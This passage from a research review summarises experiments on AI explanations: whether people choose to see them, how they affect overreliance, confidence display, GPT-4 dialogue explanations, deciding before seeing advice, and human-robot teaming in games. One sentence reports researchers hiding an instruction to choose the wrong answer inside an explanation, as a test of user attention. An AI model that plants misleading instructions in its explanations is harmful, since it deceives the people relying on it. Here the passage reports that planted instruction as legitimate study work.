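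Groups had advantages that the four questions did not measure. Participants had to decide whether the agency should deploy the system, and the explanations helped groups find arguments on both sides. One group compared two of the sample job-seekers. The system gave a woman with a degree who was looking for work in IT a 30% chance of employment, and a cleaner with only compulsory schooling a 52% chance. The counsellors in the group thought this odd, given what they knew about demand for IT skills, and saw from the explanation sheet that the woman had lost points for the district she lived in. Several people who worked alone said they missed this kind of exchange.

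Participants' ratings of their own understanding showed very little of this. On a five-point scale, 20 of the 43 gave the same rating before and after reading the explanations, 12 gave a higher one and 11 a lower one. Yet many said in conversation that they now understood the system better. Schmude and colleagues think that people rate themselves relative to how much there is to know, so learning how complex a system is can lower their rating even as their knowledge grows. One participant answered all four questions correctly but lowered their rating from 4 to 3. Four others rated themselves 4 both times, though each answered only one question correctly.

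### When people decline an explanation

All of this assumes that people want explanations. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested whether they do when the explanation might be unwelcome. The participants, who numbered 2,512 according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), acted as loan officers for a private US lender issuing real loans of $10,000. They looked at pairs of unemployed borrowers. In each pair, the AI gave one borrower a less than 10% chance of default and the other a more than 90% chance. Participants could fund only the borrower the AI favoured or override it and approve both loans.

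Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50. For the others, a $1.00 bonus depended on repayment, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper. Most could choose whether to see an explanation before deciding. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan's (2025) preregistered plan, lists three versions of the explanation. One describes only vaguely how a neural network predicts risk. Another adds a why explanation based on the borrower's finances, and the fullest also includes race and gender. The why explanations use SHAP, a method that calculates each feature's contribution by averaging how much it changes the prediction across all combinations of the other features.

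*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to want the prediction and less likely to want the explanation. According to Altiorem, they avoided explanations more often by 8.8 percentage points. The Harvard summary puts the difference at about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking for fairness.

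If these people simply disliked reading, they should have avoided any explanation. Chan therefore replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even, and the gap between the two bonus groups almost vanished. It is a little unclear whether any gap remained. The effect disappeared according to the November 2025 abstract, reprinted in *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), but "faded" according to the 2026 version.

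Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, meaning that people who stood to gain from following the AI preferred not to learn that it penalised borrowers for being non-white or female. The comparison with phone numbers supports him, but wilful ignorance explains only a gap of 9 or 10 points, and more than half of all participants skipped the explanation. Most of those who skipped it must have had other reasons, perhaps that the prediction seemed sufficient or that reading took time. Removing all moral discomfort would therefore still leave many users who never open the explanation.

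When participants did learn that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem also gives this as a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Most people still followed the AI. Those who changed their minds overrode a prediction that maximised the lender's profit because they objected to how the AI had reached it. By the measures of appropriate reliance introduced earlier, they did worse, since those measures depend only on whether the AI's output was right, not on people's reasons for rejecting it.

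Other participants could pay one cent to take a dollar from someone else's bonus. They imposed penalties 51% higher on people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part.

In Chan's second experiment, which removed the moral problem, people still undervalued explanations. Participants had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the cause, under a procedure that gave them no reason to misstate the amount. They then learned, free of charge, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate.

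This should have made the explanation worth more. A participant who knows about the certificate can discount the warning if the gap caused the label, but not if something else did. Without the explanation, she cannot tell what caused it, so her knowledge of the certificate is of little use. But the amount people were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% only when Chan took them through the reasoning. They seem to have treated the private information as a substitute for the explanation, even though its value lay in combining the two.

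Comprehension tests don't detect this kind of failure, because researchers give participants the explanation and then ask questions that it answers. The tests also don't show what people will do with what they have learned. A commander who knows that the rescue robot follows heat would get full marks on a test like Lim, Dey and Avrahami's, even when the heat comes from a boiler. But stopping the robot depends on her thinking to check the floor plan, which the test doesn't measure.

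## Experiments in which an AI advises one person

In each experiment in this section, one person makes decisions with advice from an AI. To see how people use the AI's explanations, the researchers count how often the person's final decisions are correct.

By 2021, many experiments of this kind seemed to show that explanations help. Bansal and colleagues compared eight of them and found that in every one, the AI would have done better alone than the person and AI did together. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own, the AI reached 87%, and together they reached 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate than the person, an explanation can raise accuracy simply by making people follow the AI more often. An instruction to trust the AI could do the same.

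A fairer test requires an AI about as accurate as the people it advises. People then gain little by copying the AI and can beat it only by telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which explanations are supposed to help them do. Bansal and colleagues therefore measured people's accuracy without the AI and selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate.

### Explanations added to a confidence level

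The experiment's 1,626 participants each did one of three tasks. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, others did the same with 50 book reviews, and a third group answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on logic questions. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, and those judging reviews earned an extra bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by copying the AI.

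Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence level. Some also saw a "why" explanation, which in the reviews highlighted the words that counted most towards the recommended answer. Others saw the evidence for the second most likely answer as well. An adaptive version added this opposing evidence only when the AI's confidence was low. A program selected the words in the reviews, except in one condition where a researcher chose the phrases. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote short arguments because no program could produce reasonable ones.

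On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence level, which was also higher than the AI's own score. With a why explanation added, they scored 88%. The AI's help also produced complementary performance on the other two tasks, but on none of the three did any form of explanation significantly improve performance over showing just the recommendation and confidence level.

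The averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer and logic tasks, the why explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the invented example of the commander and the boiler. On the book reviews, people who saw a why explanation did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues' summary, that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct, is therefore too broad for this task. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and 30% of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed said that they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the logic questions. Explanations may be less persuasive once people have seen the AI make obvious errors.

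The adaptive version failed because showing evidence on both sides did not help people identify the AI's mistakes. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Showing the opposing evidence for these reviews made people agree with the AI less often, but the AI was right on 18 of the 25, so people who became more suspicious also risked rejecting good advice.

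Better explanations did not make decisions about the beer reviews more accurate either, although 53% of participants found the hand-picked phrases useful, compared with 38% for the program's highlights. People's comments suggest that they rarely used the explanations to check the AI. Among those who mentioned using the highlights, about 30% said the highlights helped them read faster, and 17% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. On the logic questions, where checking takes more effort, only 2% said they used them this way.

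This experiment tested whether adding explanations to a confidence level helps. It cannot show whether explanations help people who would otherwise see only a recommendation, because no participant saw a recommendation alone. The participants were crowd workers judging everyday texts, so the result may not apply to clinicians.

### Seven formats and a bare recommendation

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, did include a group that saw only the recommendation. Their 286 participants read short descriptions of imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about them, such as what someone would probably prefer. A virtual agent suggested an answer each time and was wrong on 5 of the 14 questions. Participants saw one of seven formats or no explanation:

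- a sentence naming the most relevant feature
- a counterfactual, which named the second most likely answer and said how the story would have to change to produce it
- a small decision tree
- a relevance score for each feature
- three similar cases with their answers
- a probability for each answer
- the percentage of experts who had chosen each answer

The researchers wrote all of the explanations themselves. When the agent was wrong, the explanation supported its wrong answer.

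The format made no significant difference to accuracy, trust, or how often people accepted right or wrong advice, and no format differed significantly from the bare recommendation on these outcomes. The format did affect how understandable and usable people rated the explanations on a 30-item questionnaire. Counterfactuals had the highest average score, 177 out of 210, followed by similar cases at 172. The bare recommendation scored 158, and the probabilities scored lowest at 145.

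Silva and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals have benefits and that confidence scores have shortcomings. Their results support this only as a claim about what people find explanatory. For example, the questionnaire asked whether people could repeat the agent's steps, which a probability does not show. Presentation also mattered, because the expert percentages, which Silva and colleagues regard as another way of expressing confidence, scored 166. People may find a number more acceptable when it seems to come from other people.

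People who rated the explanations highly also tended to trust the agent more (a correlation of 0.56), but the ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.15). Asking users which format explained most would therefore give a designer some indication of their trust, but would be a poor way to choose the format that leads to the most accurate decisions.

With about 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on accuracy, which is one reason for pooling results across experiments. Participants were also told that a different agent was advising them on every question, so they could not learn how any one system behaved. According to mental-model theory, explanations should help when people can learn this.

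### Confidence levels and knowing one's own accuracy

A confidence level could help people make decisions even if it explains nothing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people given a recommendation with a confidence level outperformed both the AI and people working alone. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) did not find this benefit in *Who Should I Trust*. Their participants predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People working alone were right 72.1% of the time, the AI was right 70% of the time, and people who saw its recommendation and confidence level were right 72.0% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation and confidence level agreed with the AI more often than people working alone did, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

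Ma and colleagues think that to decide whether to follow an AI's advice, people need to know both the AI's confidence and their own chance of being right. If the AI is 65% confident, its advice is worth following for someone who has a 55% chance of being right on this case, but not for someone with an 80% chance. People have to estimate their own chance themselves, and they are poor judges of their own accuracy.

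The researchers therefore estimated each participant's chance of being right on each kind of case. Each participant made 20 predictions without help, and a program derived a set of decision rules from the answers. The participant then corrected any rules that did not match how they had been thinking. For each new profile, the program applied the rules to similar past cases with known answers and used the share that the rules got right as its estimate.

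Showing people both their own estimate and the AI's raised accuracy to 75.8%. Accuracy was 75.4% in another version, which always showed the AI's explanation but withheld its recommendation whenever the person was more likely to be right. Both figures are higher than the accuracy of the AI and of people working alone. The advantage over showing only the AI's confidence was borderline (p = 0.078 in both cases), so a larger experiment is needed to test it.

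The results on confidence levels may differ between the two experiments because the AIs made different kinds of mistakes. In the review tasks, nearly all errors came with lower confidence, so the confidence level was a good guide. In the income task, when the AI was confident and wrong, people who saw only its confidence level did especially badly compared with those who saw both estimates. Showing a confidence level cannot help people in those cases and may make them do worse.

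Both experiments showed the number and the recommendation together, so neither separates their effects. Silva and colleagues did separate them and found no difference, but they wrote the probabilities by hand. The three experiments therefore leave the benefit of an accurate confidence level, on its own, largely untested.

### Examples against highlighted features

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) tested two kinds of explanation, examples and highlighted features, separately and together in a bird identification task. The 274 participants named the species in 12 photographs with the help of reference pictures, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 (58%), about as accurate as people working alone. One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also saw which parts of the photograph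 had most influenced that answer. A third saw the answer and the two training photographs most similar to the new one, as measured by the network's internal features. A fourth saw the answer and those two photographs with the important parts highlighted.

The researchers calculated both relative AI reliance (switching to right advice) and relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice).

| Explanation | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
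|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41% | 89% |
| Highlighted features | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33% | 84% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49% | 79% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50% | 73% |

All four groups did better than both the AI alone and their own first answers, but the explanations did not increase that gain. People who saw examples, with or without highlights, switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only highlights. They also abandoned their own correct answers more often than people who saw no explanation. These differences appeared only among participants who were at least as accurate as the AI when working alone.

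Examples are probably persuasive because the program retrieves photographs with the same features that the network detected. When the network mistakes one species for another, it has detected features that the two share, so the person sees a bird of the wrong species that resembles the one in question.

In a second part of the experiment, participants had to identify the species the AI had named using only the explanation. When the AI was wrong and both examples showed the species it had named, people with examples identified that species correctly more often than people with highlights, by 34 percentage points. Examples therefore made the AI's answers easier to predict without making people better at rejecting the wrong ones. Casolin and colleagues acknowledge that identifying an AI's answer is not the same as knowing why it gave that answer, so this is a fairly limited kind of understanding.

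Earlier experiments on examples had conflicting results. Casolin and colleagues cite one by Humer and colleagues, in which examples helped people spot wrong advice about images, and one by Wang and Yin, in which highlighted features helped with both right and wrong advice but examples did not. The experiment by Casolin and colleagues used one method of each type and 12 photographs, so it can't show which type is better in general.

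### Asking the AI questions

A single fixed explanation may fail because it answers a question the person did not have. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this by letting people choose. Their 306 participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could look up five kinds of explanation:

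- how a feature affects decisions in general
- how much each feature counted in this case
- the smallest change that would reverse the decision
- what the AI would say about an altered application
- the path through a decision tree

These groups differed in how they reached the explanations. One used a dashboard with tabs, and another chose questions from a menu in a scripted dialogue. A third used the same dialogue, modified to draw attention to the features participants had named as their own reasons. In the last group, people typed questions freely, and GPT-4 picked the relevant tool and put its output into words. GPT-4 had no part in the loan recommendation, which was always a definite yes or no, so the usual reliance measures applied.

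| Group | Final accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted dialogue | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted dialogue using the person's reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 dialogue | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and all of them did worse than the AI alone. The explanations greatly increased overreliance. When the advice was wrong, people who had started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time without explanations and 11% of the time with GPT-4. The GPT-4 group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for the advice-only group, and was one percentage point more accurate.

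He et al. say that the language model amplified overreliance. It did so compared with the dashboard, but the difference from the two scripted dialogues was not significant. They also added the GPT-4 group later, outside their preregistered plan. Another result gives their claim some support, though. When people named the three features that mattered most, the GPT-4 group's choices matched the AI's actual ranking less well than those of the other groups with explanations. The GPT-4 group had access to the same tools but seems to have learned less from them.

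The researchers suggest that explanations on demand create an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. The results fit this idea, but the researchers did not test it directly. A simpler possibility is that people who typed their own questions missed explanations that a menu would have shown them. GPT-4 has since been superseded, and a newer model might choose more useful explanations or only write more convincing ones.

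People relied on the AI much more, but their reported trust rose only a little. The dashboard and the scripted dialogues made the system seem more understandable and predictable, but did not raise people's ratings of its reliability or their general trust in it.

Interactive explanations also tend to contain more information than fixed ones, so it is hard to tell whether any benefit comes from the interaction. In 2026, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues reported a laboratory experiment in Karlsruhe that kept the information equal (*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*). Its 64 non-expert participants studied counterfactuals for a system that sorted cases into two classes, and all could generate new sets of counterfactuals as often as they liked. One group had fixed settings, another had settings that the program varied at random, and the third chose which features to exclude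 and how much weight each feature should have.

Tests of understanding showed no difference between the groups. People with fixed settings thought they understood the system best, while those who controlled the settings reported the most mental demand and frustration. Participants made no decisions, so the experiment does not measure reliance. It suggests that control has little value in itself for beginners, who may not yet have an idea worth testing. Kölmel and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which an interactive version improved understanding, possibly because it provided extra information.

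### Right advice with a wrong explanation

The measures of reliance used so far count following correct advice as a success, whatever reason the AI gives for it. Suppose the rescue robot correctly sends the commander to site A, where someone is trapped, but cites a warm boiler as its evidence. She follows the advice and finds the person, so her decision counts as correct, even though she may also have learned to treat warm boilers as a sign of trapped people.

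In a bird identification study with 136 participants, Morrison and colleagues (2024) varied both whether the AI's advice was correct and whether its explanation was correct. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that incorrect explanations in this study deceived people who knew little about birds and led them to rely on the AI inappropriately. Casolin and colleagues report that experts in the study were more easily misled by correct examples accompanying wrong advice. They also note that the AI was considerably more accurate than many of the participants, so relying on it was a good strategy overall.

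Spitzer and colleagues then tested what people could do after the AI's help ended. In their experiment, 160 participants learned to tell architectural styles apart with either no help, advice alone, advice with correct explanations, or correct advice with incorrect explanations. Afterwards they classified buildings by themselves and described how they did it. Incorrect explanations left people worse at the task and with faulty ideas about what distinguishes the styles.

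The incorrect explanations also lowered accuracy while the AI was still helping. People given correct advice can get an answer wrong only by overriding it, so incorrect explanations may cause underreliance as well as false learning. In 2023, Vicente and Matute found a related effect in medical diagnosis, where people given wrong advice adopted the AI's errors.

Spitzer and colleagues are particularly concerned about language models, which can give a correct answer and explain it badly. The faithfulness tests described earlier would catch only some of these cases. They check whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour, not whether its claims are true, and participants in the architecture study received false information about buildings. A model that reaches the right answer for a bad reason could describe that reason faithfully and still teach people something untrue. To detect this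 harm, researchers have to test people without the AI, which most advice experiments do not do.

### Does deciding first prevent overreliance?

One possible problem with these experiments is that people see the AI's answer too early. It may become the starting point for their own thinking, and an explanation may strengthen its influence. Asking people to decide before they see the answer should make them think for themselves. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing.

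Early results on having people decide before seeing the AI's advice were encouraging. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reviews three of them. Green and Chen (2019) found that deciding first made people more accurate with an AI, although Bansal and colleagues point out that these people still did not outperform the AI alone. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing, which includes deciding first, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but that people liked it less. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that people who had decided first were less likely to agree with the AI.

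Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can reduce overreliance without removing it. Everyone in the loan experiment decided first, yet those with explanations gave up most of the correct answers that the AI contradicted. People also decided first in Casolin and colleagues' bird experiment, but they kept between 73% and 89% of such answers, possibly because they had been told the AI was about as accurate as an average person. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice immediately, so they cannot show how much deciding first helped. They do show that explanations can still mislead people who have already chosen an answer.

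Spillner and colleagues found another weakness in the procedure when they analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on this last step. In one explanation, the researchers had hidden an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of those who received it did not follow it.

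The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it came on the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, but such agreement is also normal. Someone who has already decided and sees that the AI agrees has little reason to read the explanation, and agreement roughly halved the time people took. Deciding first can therefore reduce people's attention to explanations.

The participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's advice to 72.3% after it. But the AI was right on 11 of the 15 cases (73%), so they would have done about as well by always following it. The participants were not careless, and those who took longest were no more accurate than those who answered quickly.

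Five 2023 studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest a different remedy. Casolin and colleagues report that overreliance in these studies fell when explanations were easier to understand, and that people used explanations more when accuracy earned a higher reward. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. On this view, overreliance is a choice that designers can influence, but having people decide first does not make the AI's answer easier to check. This view would also explain why so few people used the explanations to check the AI on the logic questions.

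For each case, Ma and colleagues estimated how likely the person and the AI were to be right. If the person was more likely to be right, the program asked for their answer before showing the AI's advice. Otherwise it showed the advice immediately. Accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 72.0% for people who always saw the advice with a confidence level, and people accepted wrong advice less often. This is the best result for any decide-first design here, but every user had to complete 20 practice cases and a session of rule editing, and users found the system more complex. Showing the two estimates without changing the order gave an accuracy of 75.8%, so much of the benefit may have come from knowing who was more likely to be right.

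Even this design did not solve the problem of an AI that is usually better than the person but wrong in a particular case. Participants were much less accurate in such cases than when the AI was wrong about something they were good at. Asking them to decide first would probably not have helped much, because their first answer was likely to be wrong too.

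## Simulated missions with an AI teammate

In most advice experiments, people could read an explanation at their own pace. When the AI is a teammate, the mission continues while people read, and each message distracts them from their own work.

The commander's work and the robot's also affect each other. If she searches a room that the robot has already cleared, the team loses time, even though neither has made a wrong decision. Researchers therefore measure how quickly or completely the team finishes the mission, as well as what the person knows about the AI teammate. The experiments below all took place in computer games, mostly with students and other young adults.

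### Knowing what the teammate is doing

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) used the building game Minecraft. A person and a collaborative robot, or "cobot", had to complete a four-level house made of 89 pieces. The cobot could gather wood and stone and make tools and planks, but only the person could build. They exchanged materials through a chest. The person could not send the cobot messages, but could see the game from the cobot's point of view in a window on the screen.

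The cobot used two small decision trees. One inferred from the person's behaviour whether she was building, chopping or crafting, and the other used this inference to help choose the cobot's next task. The researchers tested two ways of explaining these decisions. The shorter was a "what" message, a phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood". The longer showed the trees, with the path to the current decision highlighted. This is a "why" explanation plus the rest of the rule, so a careful reader could also answer "what-if" and "how-to" questions.

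In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display and another ten minutes with no explanation. Every two minutes, the game paused and they answered questions. The explanations did not help people perceive what was happening, which the two game views already showed. Both explanations improved their understanding of the cobot's decisions, and the tree helped more than the phrase. Only the tree led to significantly better answers to questions about the future, which covered what the cobot would do next, what it would do if the conditions changed and what would make it choose a more helpful action.

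A complete display of a small rule can therefore serve some of the same purposes as what-if and how-to explanations. However, each of the cobot's trees had only four possible outcomes, and the participants only had to watch. The experiment does not show whether a busy player would learn as much from such a display.

Verhagen asked similar questions while people were doing the task. His 72 participants each worked with a virtual rescue robot. They had ten minutes to find eight injured victims, hidden among 20 healthy people and animals, and deliver them to safety in a fixed order. Each participant worked with one of four versions of the robot:

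- The silent version sent a message only when it needed help.
- The transparent version sent "what" messages about its actions, findings and decisions.
- The explainable version added a reason to every message, for example that it was going to an area because it was the closest one nobody had searched.
- The adaptive version gave most reasons only once and sent only the most important messages in the last five minutes.

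Each participant completed two missions. In one, the person and the robot had four victims each and separate places to deliver them, so they hardly depended on each other. In the other, they shared one list of eight victims, and the robot had to ask for help because it couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls. The table shows the average share of situation awareness questions that participants answered correctly.

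| Robot | Separate lists | Shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% |

With separate lists, all three communicating robots gave people significantly better situation awareness than the silent one. With a shared list, only the explainable robot did. Verhagen infers that when people depend on a robot, only repeated explanations improve their awareness of it. That conclusion rests on a small difference between the explainable robot (71%) and the adaptive robot (69%). The advantage of reasons over "what" messages was also not significant in either mission.

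The silent group's scores rose from 18% to 56% when the team shared a list. Verhagen thinks this is because people pay more attention to a robot they depend on. But some of the questions also changed, and two of the eight in the shared mission were about which victims the robot could not carry or identify, which even the silent robot disclosed when it asked for help. Those two questions could account for at most 25 of the 38 percentage points, so his explanation remains plausible.

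### The cost of reading

A message saves time if it prevents a coordination mistake, but reading it takes time. Suppose the rescue robot sends its commander 40 messages during a search. A "what" message takes her 2 seconds to read, and one with a reason takes 5. She loses 45 seconds each time she searches a room the robot has already cleared.

net time saved = 45 × repeated searches avoided − 40 × reading time per message

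A new commander might avoid three repeated searches if she gets "what" messages, and four if she also gets reasons. An experienced commander can usually guess where the robot has been, so either kind of message saves her only one search.

| Commander and message | Time saved | Time spent reading | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, "what" | 135 s | 80 s | +55 s |
| New, with reasons | 180 s | 200 s | −20 s |
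| Experienced, "what" | 45 s | 80 s | −35 s |
| Experienced, with reasons | 45 s | 200 s | −155 s |

These invented figures overstate the delay, since people skip messages and can read some while walking. But they show how a true and informative message can still slow the team down, and why the same message can help one person and hinder another.

Paleja and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment, in which people played the game themselves. The 30 participants were aged 18 to 23 and had all played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each built the house alone, then built it three times with the cobot: once without an explanation, once with the phrases and once with the trees, in random order. The participants believed they were working with three different cobots, but all three ran the same program. The researchers measured performance by how long participants took to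 finish the house.

The researchers divided the participants into 13 novices and 17 experts, based on two clusters in their times for building alone. Novices finished faster with the phrases than with either the trees or no explanation. Viewers in the first experiment had learned the most from the trees, but the trees did not help novices build faster. Experts were slower with explanations than without them.

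Half of the participants also saw how the cobot inferred what they were doing. Experts with this extra information took longer than experts who saw only how the cobot chose its own tasks, while novices showed no significant difference. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already knew roughly what to expect from a cooperative cobot, so paying attention to the display hindered them more than it helped. The effect of the extra information supports this interpretation, although the researchers did not measure attention directly.

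The groups were small, and the researchers divided the participants only after seeing the two clusters, but they based the split on the times for building alone, which the explanations could not have affected. The result for experts combines the phrases and the trees, so it does not show that a short phrase slows experts down. The finding that novices benefit from a phrase but not from a tree is more specific, but it needs repeating with more than 13 people.

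In these results, the first level of Chen and colleagues' transparency model looks more useful than one would expect from the model alone. The novices benefited from being told only the cobot's current action. They had less to gain from its reasoning and the ability to predict, perhaps because they could not use that information before the situation changed.

In Verhagen's rescue missions, by contrast, there was no evidence that messages or reasons increased workload. Participants rated their workload lower with the explainable robot (30 out of 100 with separate lists and 37 with a shared list) than with the silent robot (39 and 45), but these differences were not significant. The robot's reasons were short additions to chat messages, which are easier to read than a decision tree. Participants also gave these ratings after the mission, so the ratings could miss many small delays.

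The adaptive robot repeated fewer of its reasons and sent fewer messages late in the mission, yet its users scored almost as high on situation awareness as those who received a reason every time. The experiment was too small to show that the two styles are equally good, but it gives designers some grounds for leaving out reasons the person has already read.

### When the human and the robot depend on each other

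Verhagen scored team performance by averaging three percentages: the time left, the share of victims rescued and the share rescued in the correct order. The robot's communication style had no significant effect on this score. Sharing a list lowered the score, raised average workload from 34.5 to 39.4, and reduced people's trust in the robot and their reliance on it.

Earlier studies had found that interdependence improved performance. The results probably differ because the human in Verhagen's task depended on a robot with serious limitations. The human had to carry some victims for the robot and identify others, but the robot never had to make up for the human's limitations. Teams where each member has something the other lacks may work quite differently.

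Giving reasons did seem to affect how the team divided the work. When the list was shared, people working with the silent or transparent robot rescued a larger share of the victims themselves than they did with separate lists. This share did not increase significantly for people working with the explainable or adaptive robot. Participants with these two robots also left significantly more of the victims they had found for the robot to rescue than participants with the silent robot did. Those with the adaptive robot also left significantly more than those with the transparent robot, but the difference between the explainable and transparent robots was not significant.

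Some of the benefit Verhagen attributes to explanations may come from telling people the robot's plan. In one message, the transparent robot announced that it was moving to a particular area, and the explainable robot added that it was going there to pick up a particular victim. The addition explains the movement, but it also tells the person what the robot will do next, so she can leave that victim and look for another. A longer "what" message that named the victim would test this possibility.

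Verhagen also found that teams performed better when the person had higher situation awareness, reported a lower workload and sent more messages to the robot. Trust and reliance did not predict performance. Each additional percentage point of situation awareness was associated with an increase in team performance of 0.10 points with separate lists and 0.27 points with a shared list.

This relationship may help explain why better situation awareness did not lead to significantly better performance. With a shared list, people working with the explainable robot scored about 15 points higher on situation awareness than those with the silent robot. At 0.27 points of team performance per point of awareness, that difference corresponds to about 4 points of performance, which would be hard to detect with 18 people in each group. The calculation assumes that awareness improves performance, but good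 players may instead have had more attention left for watching the robot.

The number of messages people sent the robot had a similar relationship with performance. Each additional message was associated with 0.29 more points when the lists were separate and 0.70 more when the list was shared. People sent more messages in the shared mission than in the separate one, but only if their robot also communicated. A communicating robot may therefore encourage people to share information, which Verhagen's robot used to avoid repeating searches.

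Working closely together can also change how people react to a robot's mistakes. In a later experiment with 80 people, Verhagen had a virtual agent give incorrect advice during a rescue mission and tracked people's trust in it over time. Trust returned to its original level after the mistake in teams where the person and the agent acted independently, but not in teams that carried out some actions jointly. However, trust in the joint teams more closely matched how trustworthy the agent actually was. People who act jointly with a robot may learn more about its limits, so a lasting fall in trust may mean that they have judged it correctly.

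### Trust without better performance

In Verhagen's first experiment, people trusted all three communicating robots more than the silent one and felt that they understood them better. Adding reasons to "what" messages made no significant difference to either rating, so most of the gain in trust seems to have come from the robot communicating at all. Verhagen thinks the reasons may have added too little information to matter. Some added almost none, such as the explanation that the robot had delivered a victim because this was the victim to be rescued.

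Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, studied the effect of displaying an agent's intentions. Their 60 participants each played 50 missions, lasting 50 seconds each, in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. In the game, a person and an agent share a kitchen and try to complete as many recipes as possible. The players had to coordinate their tasks and their movements.

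Half of the participants saw extra information about the agent's intentions. Le Guillou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intention: distal (the overall goal), proximal (what to do here and now) and motor (the movement itself). In a kitchen, these might be a recipe, the next ingredient and the path to it. In this report's terms, such a display combines "what" messages with projections, but it does not give reasons for choosing one recipe over another.

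People who saw the intentions trusted the agent more and credited it with a larger part of the team's work. They also thought the collaboration ran more smoothly, though this difference was borderline (p = 0.056). Their scores did not differ significantly from the other group's. Both groups improved with practice.

The people who saw the intentions also pressed fewer keys. Le Guillou and colleagues interpret the results as showing that these people were more willing to hand control to the agent. That fits with the larger contribution they credited to the agent, but they may also have pressed fewer keys because they spent time looking at the extra information. Their scores did not fall significantly, so the display may have let them reach a similar result with less effort.

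It is less clear whether the additional trust was justified. Participants who did more themselves tended to score higher, while those who credited the agent with more of the work tended to score lower. Le Guillou and colleagues take this as a sign that acting alone was more efficient in this task than trying to coordinate. The display also raised people's estimates of the agent's contribution more than it raised the contribution itself. If the agent was a weak partner, the display improved people's opinion of it without good reason.

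This would count against the prediction in Chen and colleagues' transparency model that information about an agent helps people trust it to the right degree. But the experiment did not vary how good the agent was, and participants learned what the agent intended, not how likely it was to succeed. Seeing a confidence level might have helped them decide when to do the work themselves.

Ratings and performance also diverged in the Minecraft experiment. Paleja and colleagues found that participants rated the cobot as more intelligent, closer to them and a better teammate when it showed its decision trees than when it gave no explanation. They report similar ratings from novices and experts, although explanations slowed the experts down. Trust rose significantly only among participants who saw just the cobot's own decision process, so this result does not fully support their statement that all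 users found the cobot with trees more trustworthy.

### Choosing a type for a team leader

Verhagen left confidence levels, contrastive explanations and counterfactuals out of his rescue experiment. He could not attach a confidence level to every message, and the other two would have made the messages much longer. *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style* (Kap, 2022), a master's thesis that Verhagen co-supervised, included them. Kap wanted to know whether a robot works better with a human team leader if it fits its explanations to the leader's role.

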